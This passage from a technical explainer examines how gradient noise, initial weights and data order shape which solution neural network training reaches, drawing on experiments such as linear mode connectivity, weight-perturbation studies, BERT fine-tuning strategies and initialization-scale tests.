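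Switching to full-batch descent with standard settings produced sharp networks that fit the training data poorly and did badly on new images. Geiping and colleagues had to train for more steps, limit the length of large gradients (gradient clipping) and add an explicit regulariser. They modelled this regulariser on the second term of the modified objective F described earlier, which penalises the average squared length of minibatch gradients. Its effect is approximately the same as the average effect of the noise they removed.

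Geiping and colleagues' experiment refutes the claim that good accuracy requires random minibatches. It shows that a regulariser can replace gradient noise, but noise may still have an effect when it is present. They call gradient noise "an intermediate factor". Some of the apparent benefit of noise may also come from easier optimisation, since people have spent years tuning architectures and learning rates for small batches.

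Classifiers with equal accuracy can also learn different functions, as Summers and Dinneen showed with classifiers that disagreed in their predictions. A stricter test would check whether full-batch and minibatch runs disagree with each other more than two minibatch runs do.

### Volume, fit and complexity

Real networks rarely reach exactly zero loss, so a sharp division between settings that fit and settings that don't is too crude. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces it with a trade-off between fit and volume. As Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain it, the Bayesian posterior favours the region of parameter space with the lowest free energy, which for n training examples is approximately

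nL + λ log n.

L is the average loss at the best point in the region. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity by how fast the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the loss is required to be closer to its minimum. If the loss is θ², the settings with loss within 1/n of the minimum have |θ| < n^(−1/2), so λ = ½. If the loss is θ⁴, they have |θ| < n^(−1/4), so λ = ¼. For a million examples, these limits on |θ| are 0.001 and about 0.03. A direction in which the loss does not change adds nothing to λ.

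Ordinary sharpness doesn't measure differences in the local learning coefficient, λ. Making a quadratic bowl four times as sharp halves its width at every n and leaves λ unchanged, whereas a lower λ gives an advantage that grows with n. The coefficient also avoids the objection to flat minima that rescaling parameters can change sharpness without changing the function. In the model with output θ₁θ₂x, the settings (1, 1) and (4, ¼) differ about eightfold in sharpness, but both have λ = ½.

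A simple solution can have more posterior weight than a more accurate one until there is enough data. Suppose the simple solution has λ = 10 and the accurate one has λ = 30 and a loss that is 0.01 lower. With 5,000 examples, the simple solution's penalty for fit is 50 higher and its penalty for complexity is about 170 lower, so the posterior overwhelmingly favors it. The two are level at about 20,000 examples, and with more data the accurate solution has more weight.

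These are statements about the posterior, and SGD need not sample from it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls exact Bayesian sampling the strong volume hypothesis and judges it likely false for real networks. Langevin dynamics would sample correctly in principle but take unrealistically long, and SGD's distribution also differs from the posterior on small scales. Liu and colleagues' experiment is a clear practical counterexample. Plain SGD stayed near weights fitted to random labels, whereas a true posterior sampler would eventually reach the same distribution from any starting point.

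A weaker claim is that SGD resembles a posterior sampler only within the region it can reach. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material with some hard-to-enter passages. They find that, under reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior (the ordinary posterior with the contrasts between probabilities weakened or strengthened), adjusted for how accessible each place is. This would explain why Bayesian calculations are often useful, but one would still need to know which region training enters.

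### Common inputs and rare ones

If the volume argument is right, repeated runs should behave similarly on common inputs, and it should be possible to predict their average performance without training any of them. Mingard and colleagues' Gaussian process came within about 0.3 percentage points of SGD's test error in the main experiment. But the exact function each run learns would remain unpredictable. If two runs had a 98% chance of agreeing on each image, independently of the other images, they would agree on every image in a set of 100 about 13% of the time, and practically never on every image in a set of 10,000.

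The argument gives no similar assurance about rare inputs. Madhow and Wang bound the error rate on new inputs from the training distribution, so a network that meets a 1% bound could still be wrong on every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of the data. The bound doesn't cover inputs from outside that distribution.

In the 27-setting model, let x₁ indicate a cow and x₂ grass, and let the training examples be a photograph with both (correct output 1) and one with neither (correct output 0). Four settings fit these examples, and they compute "cow", "grass", "cow and grass" and "cow or grass". For a cow on a beach, "cow" and "cow or grass" output 1, while the other two output 0. Adding parameters would not break the tie between "cow" and "grass" as long as the architecture and the prior treat both inputs alike, because swapping the two inputs' weights turns every setting for one function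 into a setting for the other. Which of the two is learned would have to depend on the initial weights, data order or some other detail of the run.

Real architectures favor some features over others. If a network can represent a grassy texture in many more ways than the shape of a cow, the volume argument implies that nearly every run will rely on grass. The runs would then differ little even on images of cows on a beach, and most of the networks would misclassify those images.

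## The view that noise sends identical recipes to different solutions

A third group of researchers thinks training amplifies small random differences until runs of the same recipe end in lastingly different solutions. On this view, gradient noise can cause this without favouring any kind of solution, as long as it makes two runs slightly different early enough. These researchers think it matters which solution a run reaches, whereas it would hardly matter if nearly all the parameter settings that fit the data computed similar functions.

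### How a small lead grows

Suppose that θ₁ (the weight on the cow) and θ₂ (the weight on the grass) are each a product of three weights. If the three weights in a product start equal, they stay equal, so θ₁ = u₁³ and θ₂ = u₂³. With small steps, each u grows at a rate proportional to

(2 − θ₁ − θ₂)u².

The bracket is the remaining error, which is the same for both features. Because of the factor u², a larger weight grows faster even relative to its size. The difference between 1/u₁ and 1/u₂ therefore never changes.

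If u₁ starts at 0.01 and u₂ at 0.0099, these reciprocals are 100 and about 101. When θ₁ + θ₂ reaches 2, they are about 0.82 and 1.83, so θ₁ ≈ 1.84 and θ₂ ≈ 0.16. A 1% lead has made the network rely almost entirely on the cow, and no error remains to make it learn the grass. If the grass has the 1% lead instead, the two values swap, and the output for a cow on a beach is 0.16 instead of 1.84.

The amount of amplification depends on the network. With two weights per feature, as in the earlier version of this model, the ratio between the features stays constant. With three weights that start ten times larger, the same 1% lead grows only to 1.15 against 0.85.

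The lead could come from the initial weights or from gradient noise. Cows and grass vary in prominence from one photograph to the next, so the first few minibatches may happen to favour one of them. Similarly, in the earlier saddle calculation, the sign of a tiny perturbation determined which side training continued on.

### Copying a network partway through training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured how long image classifiers stay sensitive to such differences. They trained a network for k steps and made two copies. They then trained both copies to the end with different data orders and different random augmentations, which gave two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂. Finally, they measured the error of networks at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them,

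αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1.

The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two trained networks. If it was below 2 percentage points, they counted the networks as linearly connected, a property called linear mode connectivity.

With k = 0, the copies shared only their initial weights. For every network except the smallest, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. Different data orders and augmentations are therefore enough to separate two runs that start from identical weights. When Frankle and colleagues made the copies later, the barrier disappeared. The table gives the point at which this happened, measured on test images. (ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.)

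| Network | Training images | When the barrier disappears |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | No barrier from the start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Pass 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 (20%) |

On the training images, the barrier disappeared later for ResNet-50, and for Inception-v3 it remained at every copying point they tried.

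Copies made later also have less time to move apart, which might have explained the trend. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps regardless of k, restarting the learning rate schedule each time. The barriers hardly changed, so the trend comes from the state of the network when the copies separate.

Two networks with a loss barrier on the straight line between them may still be joined by a curved path of nearly constant loss. Earlier researchers had found such paths between independently trained image classifiers, and Frankle and colleagues expected them between their own networks too. Their experiment shows that noise early in training affects which linearly connected region a run ends in.

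### Changing a single weight

Frankle and colleagues' copies received different noise at every step after they separated. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, instead made a single change to one copy's weights, then trained both copies on the same minibatches with the same augmentations, so any further divergence had to come from training amplifying that change.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change at the start of training led to a large barrier even when it was only 0.01% as large as the initial weights. Changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect when made after just 0.5% of training, and halfway through, a change had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier.

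Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, unlike small errors in chaotic systems such as the weather, to which the paper's title alludes. Kwok and colleagues do not know what sets the actual growth rate. They found that larger batches, a slower initial increase in the learning rate, and a wider but shallower network each reduced the sensitivity. Combining the last two reduced it further but did not remove the barrier for changes made at the start of training.

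Both copies received the same minibatches and still diverged, so gradient noise is only one of the things that can separate two runs. Any slight change to the weights at the start can do it, including rounding on a graphics processor. This would explain why Summers and Dinneen found nearly as much variation in accuracy from hardware arithmetic as from data order, and why the effects were not additive. Once one source of randomness has separated the runs, the others can add little.

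### Networks that differ only in the order of their neurons

One objection is that two networks can have very different weights, with a barrier between them, and still compute the same function. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute |x| by giving one unit an incoming weight of 1 and the other −1, then adding their outputs. Swapping the two units gives a second network that also computes |x|. Halfway between these networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x.

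Rahim Entezari and colleagues proposed that differences in neuron order account for the barriers between independently trained networks. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed algorithms to remove these differences, a procedure called permutation matching. It pairs each neuron in one network with a similar neuron in the same layer of the other, comparing either their weights or their outputs on the same inputs. It then reorders the second network's neurons along with their connections, which leaves the network's function unchanged. If the barrier disappears, the two networks were in the same linearly connected region apart from the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues report that several groups have found this for networks with different initial weights.

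Matching can fail because neurons can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all. A barrier that remains may therefore reflect a real difference or a poor match. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, matching did not reduce the barriers at all. This is plausible because their copies started with the same neurons in the same positions, so training was unlikely to swap them. They cannot rule out that a better algorithm would find a match, but they consider it unlikely because the same method reduces barriers between networks with different initial weights.

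Reordering a network's neurons never changes its outputs, so even a perfect match between two networks' neurons could not remove a difference in their predictions, such as the one Summers and Dinneen found between their classifiers.

### Barriers and behaviour

Barriers are a poor guide to how differently two networks behave. The two networks that compute |x| behave identically despite the barrier between them. In the simplest cow-and-grass model, there is no barrier between (2, 0) and (0, 2), but these two solutions give different outputs for a cow on a beach.

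Frankle and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real networks when they counted the test images that two copies classified differently. For their full-sized MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this number barely depended on when in training they made the copies, although it fell gradually for the latest copies of some ResNet-20 variants. Copies with a large barrier between them disagreed about as often as copies with none. Noise therefore continues to affect individual predictions after it has stopped affecting which region a run ends in, and the early separation of runs cannot be the main reason they disagree.

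The result was different for networks with most of their weights pruned. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an earlier proposal by Frankle and Michael Carbin, holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that could have reached full accuracy on their own. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the sparsest of these subnetworks reach full accuracy only when training is stable to noise. In pruned ResNet-20 networks, disagreements fell from about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images to about 350 once the barrier had disappeared. Better accuracy explains only part of the fall, because disagreements also fell from 50% to 21% of the largest number possible at each error rate.

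Kwok and colleagues offer some evidence that barriers accompany differences in internal computation. The earlier and larger the change to one copy, the less similar the two copies' representations were near the output. Averaging the outputs of less similar networks also improved accuracy more, which suggests that they made different mistakes. This relation did not hold for fine-tuned vision transformers, and networks with no barrier between them still had somewhat different representations.

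### Language models with different strategies

The best evidence that separate regions can correspond to different behaviour comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, in which Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, an early language model, that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. A model that only compares words would classify "the lawyer thanked the judge" as implying "the judge thanked the lawyer". Ordinary test examples rarely expose this shortcut, so researchers use test sets in which it gives the wrong answer.

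Juneja and colleagues took 100 models fine-tuned with different seeds. For each pair, they measured the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between the models, using ordinary examples of the task. They grouped models with low barriers between them. The smaller group had 12 models, and its accuracy on ordinary examples was almost the same as the larger group's (83.9% against 84.4%). On the examples designed to catch word matching, the smaller group averaged 9.6% and the larger one 30.1%.

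The smaller group seems to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger group uses some grammatical structure. But the larger group still fails on most of these examples, and it tends to rely on a different shortcut, labeling a sentence as implying any complete phrase within it. Juneja and colleagues found that group membership predicted performance on the special examples much better than sharpness did.

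They also repeated the comparison partway through fine-tuning, on a task of recognising questions with the same meaning. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved to the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. A model's eventual strategy may therefore be predictable early in fine-tuning. The strategies differed much less on this task, with average scores of 0.436 and 0.424 on its special test set (where 1 is perfect).

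The seed set both the order of the data and the initial weights of a new output layer, so these experiments do not separate gradient noise from initialization. The groups largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole model, which suggests that the random output layer contributed to the split. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only the data order varied. One model of 48 ended up apart from the rest, and it generalized better than all the others to unfamiliar kinds of sentence. This shows that data order can matter, but one model is too few to estimate how often it does.

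The split also depends on the pretrained model. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. RoBERTa also did better on the word-matching examples. But more pretraining does not always make fine-tuning more stable. On two tasks, Kwok and colleagues found the largest barriers when they started from the most heavily pretrained version of BERT.

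### Forks that lead to the same place

Small differences can also change how long a network takes to learn without changing what it eventually learns. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, throughout 40 runs of each training setup. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that training moves between a small number of unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics. The map of these states is a single line if every run visits them in the same order, and it has a fork if some runs take a different route.

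Hu and colleagues found no forks for image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a 100-class version of CIFAR-10). They did find forks on two artificial tasks, addition with remainders and discovering which 3 of 40 input bits determined the answer. Runs that took a detour learned later, sometimes by thousands of passes through the data. A run's route accounted for over 95% of the variation in learning time on both tasks. This analysis uses the states visited over the entire run, so it explains learning time after the fact but does not forecast it.

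The forks came from the training setup more than the task. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalization and residual connections, two standard stabilising features, from the CIFAR-100 network, a fork appeared. Most runs then took about 3,500 steps to reach 40% accuracy, but those that made a detour took about 7,300 on average. When they added layer normalization to the addition network, lowered the learning rate and used smaller batches, the fork disappeared and the network learned about 30 times faster. They made these changes together, so the experiment does not show which one helped. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, however, so sensitivity to the seed does not simply increase with noise.

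*PolyPythias* applies the same method to the pretraining of small language models. Except for two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, all runs followed a single line, and models of the same size changed state at about the same step. Forks during pretraining may therefore be uncommon, although the 14 or so weight statistics used could easily miss a difference in what a model has learned.

### One algorithm for addition or several

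Researchers have also asked whether networks that solve the same problem perfectly can solve it differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on circles, and the researchers identified two ways that networks used these points.

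In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two points. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, and their sum, 390°, is the position of 1. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15°. So does the midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 on a clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can read the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. This works less well when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The networks compensate by combining several circles with different spacings.

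Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In the Pizza algorithm, but not the Clock algorithm, the network's confidence in the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. The pattern they found depended mainly on the width of the network and on how freely it could adjust its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different inputs. The designer chooses both in advance. The main experiments did not vary the seed by itself, so they are weak evidence that noise selects the algorithm.

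McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that there are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine a number from 0 to 11. Only 7, for example, leaves remainders of 1 and 3. The modulus here, 59, is prime, so it cannot be split up exactly like this. Instead, each group of neurons responds to answers that lie close together when the numbers are placed around a circle at a particular spacing, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups support. The number of spacings required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. But many combinations of spacings would work, so two runs could share this algorithm and still differ in most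 of their weights.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of the networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type. In both, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons, and these inputs formed a disc, as expected from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. A simpler network that received the two numbers' representations side by side needed four dimensions, so the architecture can still change the internal representation.

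This disagreement concerns only the networks' internal computation. There are just 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, and the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared answered every test question correctly, so there is no new sum on which they could give different answers, even if they use different algorithms.

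## Whether noise erases the starting point

Gradient noise could make a trained network easier to predict by erasing the effect of its initial weights, or harder to predict by adding randomness. It can also do both. In the earlier model with correct outputs 7, 5, 1 and −1 and η = 0.1, one step moves θ to 0.9θ + 0.1y, where y is the output that SGD draws. If two runs start 10 apart and draw the same outputs, they are 0.0003 apart after 100 steps. If they start at the same θ but draw different outputs, they end up about 1 apart on average.

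Running the same noise from different starting points shows how much of the starting point's influence remains, as with Kwok and colleagues' altered copies. Running different noise from the same starting point is a separate comparison that shows how much the particular noise draw matters, as with Frankle and colleagues' branched copies.

In the simplest cow-and-grass model, unlike the one-parameter model above, the output for a cow on a beach depends only on the starting point, not on the noise.

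### When two runs approach each other

Suppose a model has one parameter, and two training runs near a perfect fit use the same minibatches. Each step multiplies the gap between the runs' parameter values by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the minibatch's loss. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of ln|1 − ηh|. The gap shrinks over time if this exponent is negative and grows if it is positive.

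In an earlier case, half the training examples had a curvature of 9 and half a curvature of 25, with η = 0.1 and B = 1. The two factors have sizes 0.1 and 1.5, so the exponent is (ln 0.1 + ln 1.5)/2, or about −0.95. The gap typically shrinks by about 60% per step, even though the average of θ² over all runs grows.

With many parameters, each step multiplies the gap by a matrix, and the exponent is the long-run growth rate of the product of these matrices. Chemnitz and Engel (2025) prove in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* that SGD has some chance of ending arbitrarily close to a given perfect-fit minimum if the exponent there is negative, and no chance if it is positive. The theorem covers networks with a single output and minibatches of one example, though Chemnitz and Engel expect it to extend further. Their condition excludes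 fewer minima than the 2018 stability condition of Lei Wu and colleagues.

The exponent only measures gaps across the manifold of minima. No example's loss changes along the manifold, so to first order an SGD step doesn't change the gap between two runs in that direction. Two runs can therefore approach the manifold without approaching each other, as they do in the cow-and-grass model. Chemnitz and Engel's result helps to predict which minima SGD cannot reach, but not which of the others it will reach.

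Applying the exponent to a whole training run is also difficult. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) compares the problem to estimating Lyapunov exponents in chaotic systems. A negative exponent also doesn't mean that the runs converge on a good solution. In Ziyin and colleagues' example with factors of 0.2 and 2.6, the exponent at the maximum is about −0.33, so runs from different starting points all end at the maximum. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) applies the same test to saddle points.

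### An experiment with the size of the initial weights

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the starting point survives training in image classifiers. They trained a nine-layer residual network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, after multiplying its random initial weights by a scale between 0.1 and 2.5, where 1 is a standard choice. They tested 25 scales, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, training 6,250 networks in total. They trained each network for 300 passes through the data without augmentation, using a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell.

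Test accuracy at each scale is the average over the ten seeds, using the weights from the pass with the lowest validation loss. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest of these averages. With plain SGD and minibatches of 128, the average fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. Training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, so fitting the training data did not erase the effect of the starting scale. The spread was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 with Muon, another optimiser that transforms the gradient before each step. Momentum barely reduced SGD's spread at this batch size, but with minibatches of 16 it cut the spread from 22.8 to 10.9 points.

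The choice of checkpoint does not explain the contrast between SGD and Adam. After the last pass, SGD reached 85.6% validation accuracy at one extreme scale and 61.2% at the other, while Adam reached 88.5% and 86.3%.

Das and colleagues compared different scales of the initial weights, not different random draws. Each seed fixed both the draw and the minibatch order, and averaging over seeds removed most of the effect of both. The experiment therefore does not test whether two draws at the same scale lead to the same network. A large spread also does not mean that accuracy was hard to predict. With SGD and minibatches of 128, the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.3 to 0.7 points at the scales for which they report it, so someone who knew the scale and had a few earlier runs could have forecast the next run's accuracy closely.

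The initialization scale may matter partly because it changes the effective learning rate. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each unit, so multiplying a layer's weights by c leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. The gradient becomes 1/c as large, and a step changes the weights by only 1/c² as much relative to their size. The largest scale is 25 times the smallest, so the relative step differs by a factor of 625 at the start of training. The poor accuracy at large scales could therefore come from very small effective steps rather than from the function the initial weights compute.

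### A clock for forgetting

Das and colleagues propose that the number of passes is the wrong measure of how long SGD has had to erase its starting point. They use

T = (1/B) Σ ηₙ²,

where the sum runs over all steps. The two-weight model with minima on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 shows where this comes from, because each step multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²g². On the curve, the minibatch slope g averages zero and has variance σ²/B. After many small steps, about e^(−σ²T) of the imbalance is left.

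When the number of passes is fixed, smaller batches increase T by adding steps and by making each step noisier. Minibatches of 16 give eight times as many steps as minibatches of 128, and each step adds eight times as much to T because its noise has eight times the variance. At equal learning rates, T is therefore 64 times as large.

The table lists Das and colleagues' results for plain SGD without weight decay, ordered by T. The sums ignore the gradual fall in the learning rate, as Das and colleagues' estimates do. Several rows, including both runs of 5,000 passes, come from one seed per scale.

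| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes | T | Σηₙ² | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 0.09 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | 1.6 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 75 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 940 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 7,500 | 4.5 |

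The spread falls sharply once T is above about 1, which explains why 5,000 passes at a low learning rate hardly helped. (In the last row, the networks fit only 90.8% of the training images, so that result is less comparable.)

However, the results follow Σηₙ² almost as well as T, and this sum measures the effect of finite steps rather than noise. The table's best evidence for noise comes from comparing the second and third rows. The learning rate started at the same value in both, and the long run with minibatches of 128 took about twice as many steps, yet its spread was slightly larger. But the difference is only about three points, and Das and colleagues did not train any networks with the full dataset in each batch.

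In their two-weight example, large steps can erase most of the starting point's effect early in training, but only lasting noise erases the rest. Training starts at (1, 6), where the imbalance is −35, and the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². With exact gradients and η = 0.01, the imbalance stays close to −35. With η = 0.04, it shrinks to about −3 within 20 steps, then stops changing once the weights reach the curve w₁w₂ = 1. When the target varies among 0, 1 and 2, the minibatch gradients are never all zero, and SGD eventually removes the imbalance at both learning rates.

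### Weight decay and adaptive steps

Weight decay also erases the imbalance, even without noise. With a penalty of strength κ, the imbalance in a linear network shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2κΣηₙ). The shrinkage depends on κΣηₙ, which grows with the learning rate rather than its square.

The image classifier results fit this clock well. With minibatches of 128, Das and colleagues obtained a spread of 18.5 points at η = 0.001 and κ = 0.01, and 17.4 points at η = 0.01 and κ = 0.001. The weight-decay clock is 0.94 in both cases, although T differs by a factor of 100. When κ was raised to 0.005 at η = 0.01, the clock rose to 4.7 and the spread fell to 0.9 points. Noise therefore did not remove the dependence on the starting point in these runs.

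Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so the changes in w₁² and w₂² no longer cancel to first order, and the imbalance can change by an amount proportional to η instead of η². The two-weight example suggests that noise still matters with Adam. Full-batch Adam moved the imbalance only from −35 to about −27 before the gradient vanished, whereas minibatch Adam removed it. Das and colleagues argue that networks with batch normalization do not stall in this way. However, all their classifiers used minibatches, so the low spread with Adam does not show whether noise was necessary.

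They also tested a standard, well-tuned recipe for SGD, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. With minibatches of 128, accuracy was 94.2% at both extreme scales, so this recipe's accuracy can be predicted without knowing the initial scale, at least within the range tested. But the recipe changes several things at once, and augmentation alone had reduced the spread at the low learning rate from 26.5 to 18.9 points.

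With minibatches of 16, the same recipe gave an average accuracy of 86.5% at the smallest scale. The standard deviation between seeds was 6.4 points, compared with 0.1 for minibatches of 128. Some runs nearly diverged in the first pass and never fully recovered. The difference between the two scales remained small. Training can therefore erase the effect of the initial weights' scale while other random choices leave a lasting effect. The minibatch order may be one of these choices, but the initial draw changed with it, so these runs can't separate their effects. Das and colleagues attribute the failures to unstable training and suggest raising the learning rate gradually at the start.

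### What noise erases in linear networks

For linear networks, theorists can separate the effect of noise from that of step size by letting the steps become infinitely small. *SGD vs GD* (Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, 2024) compares exact gradient flow in a two-layer linear network with a continuous model of SGD that includes fresh label noise. It tracks a determinant calculated from all the weights, which is zero when the hidden units are redundant in a certain sense.

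With one input, one output and two hidden units, the determinant is the square of a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, where a and b are a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The determinant is zero if both units have the same ratio of outgoing to incoming weight, and a single unit could then replace them. One step of SGD multiplies a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ by 1 − η²g², the same factor by which it multiplies the imbalance.

Varre and colleagues prove that gradient flow keeps the determinant at its initial value. With label noise, the determinant shrinks exponentially from any starting value, so the influence of that value fades. The rate depends on the learning rate, the noise strength and the data, but not on the particular draw of noise. Two runs that start with the same determinant but draw different noise therefore have exactly the same determinant at every moment, even if their weights differ.

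A determinant near zero only means that the weights are close to losing at least one independent direction. It is uninformative if it starts at zero, as it always does when the hidden layer has fewer units than the inputs and outputs combined. For networks with one output, Varre and colleagues show in more detail that noise pushes the larger and smaller singular values of the first layer apart, while a second effect pulls them towards zero. These results support predictions about a network's internal structure, but they do not imply that its outputs become easier to predict, since many different pairs of layers compute the same function.

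The proof relies on the continuous model. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) offers some evidence, from a related kind of network, that such models are realistic. On a problem with 40 examples and 100 inputs, five runs of SGD with different random draws had training and validation losses similar to those of five simulations of the paper's continuous model.

### The order in which a network learns

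Noise might also change the path of training. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, study networks that start with small weights and learn to reproduce a fixed matrix. The network learns the matrix's singular values one after another, with pauses near saddle points in between. In a two-layer network without noise, the learned part w of a singular value s grows according to

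dw/dt = 2(s − w)w.

If s is 3 for one part and 1 for another, and both start at 0.001, they reach half their final size at times 1.33 and 3.45. If the first part starts ten times smaller, it reaches half its final size at 1.72, still before the second.

Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD keeps this order and mainly changes how long each stage takes, with stages lasting longer in their experiments than with full gradients. The noise affecting each part peaks before the network has fully learned that part. Without label noise, it then fades to zero, and SGD ends at the same solution as gradient flow. With label noise, the weights keep fluctuating around that solution, with a distribution close to the Gibbs distribution described earlier.

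These results support forecasts of the order of learning and the final function more than forecasts of timing. The derivation behind them assumes that the layers stay balanced throughout training, so there is no imbalance for noise to remove. This may explain why the results seem to conflict with Varre and colleagues' finding that noise changes the solution, although experiments without the assumption gave qualitatively similar results. Unlike the cow-and-grass task, this task also has only one best function, so noise cannot influence a choice between functions.

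The order of learning is less certain when two singular values are close. If they are 1.05 and 1, and the larger one starts at 0.0001 and the smaller at 0.001, the equation gives learning times of 4.41 and 3.45, so the network learns the smaller one first. If training stops between those times, the starting weights affect what the network has learned, even though a longer run would end with the same function from either start.

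## How much noise matters in training large models

Most of the experiments described so far trained small networks on the same examples many times. Large language models, by contrast, train on most of their text once or a few times. The optimiser is usually a version of Adam, a minibatch can contain millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the learning rate usually falls to a small fraction of its peak by the end of training. Each of these differences changes either the amount of gradient noise or its effect.

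In single-pass training, every minibatch is a fresh sample from the data distribution. On average, its gradient equals the gradient of the loss on new data, so the model cannot improve its training loss by memorising a small dataset. Gradient noise therefore does not determine whether the model memorises or learns. But if cows always appear with grass in the data, fresh samples do not determine whether the model learns to recognise the cow or the grass.

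### A shared path or a fork

*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) tested two hypotheses about how batch size affects single-pass training. Under the first, noisy and less noisy training diverge and learn different functions. Under the second, both follow the same "golden path", and noise only adds jitter and slows progress.

The experiments used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-5m (a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with about five million images), another trained on ImageNet, and the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2-small trained on web text. ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so the ImageNet run made ten passes with data augmentation. For comparison, each model was also trained for many passes over a small subset of its data.

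Large batches levelled off at a worse test loss than small ones when data was repeated, despite being ahead at first, but with fresh data they had the lower loss after any given number of steps. They also used more data per step, with a batch of 512 using eight times as much as a batch of 64. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples instead, larger batches did worse. Small batches therefore seem to help in single-pass training because they allow more steps for the same data, not because their noise leads to better solutions. A better solution was possible, since adding weight decay improved the loss on CIFAR-5m.

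To test whether noise had sent training down a different path, they reduced it partway through by increasing the batch size. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 of 4,800 steps, then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as a run that used batches of 512 throughout, but somewhat behind it. If the noise had sent training down a different path, the loss would have stayed on a separate curve.

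Vyas and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the models' predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If one model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. After the switch, the distance between the model and a large-batch model with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different seeds. The same was true of CIFAR-5m classifiers that all started from the same initial weights.

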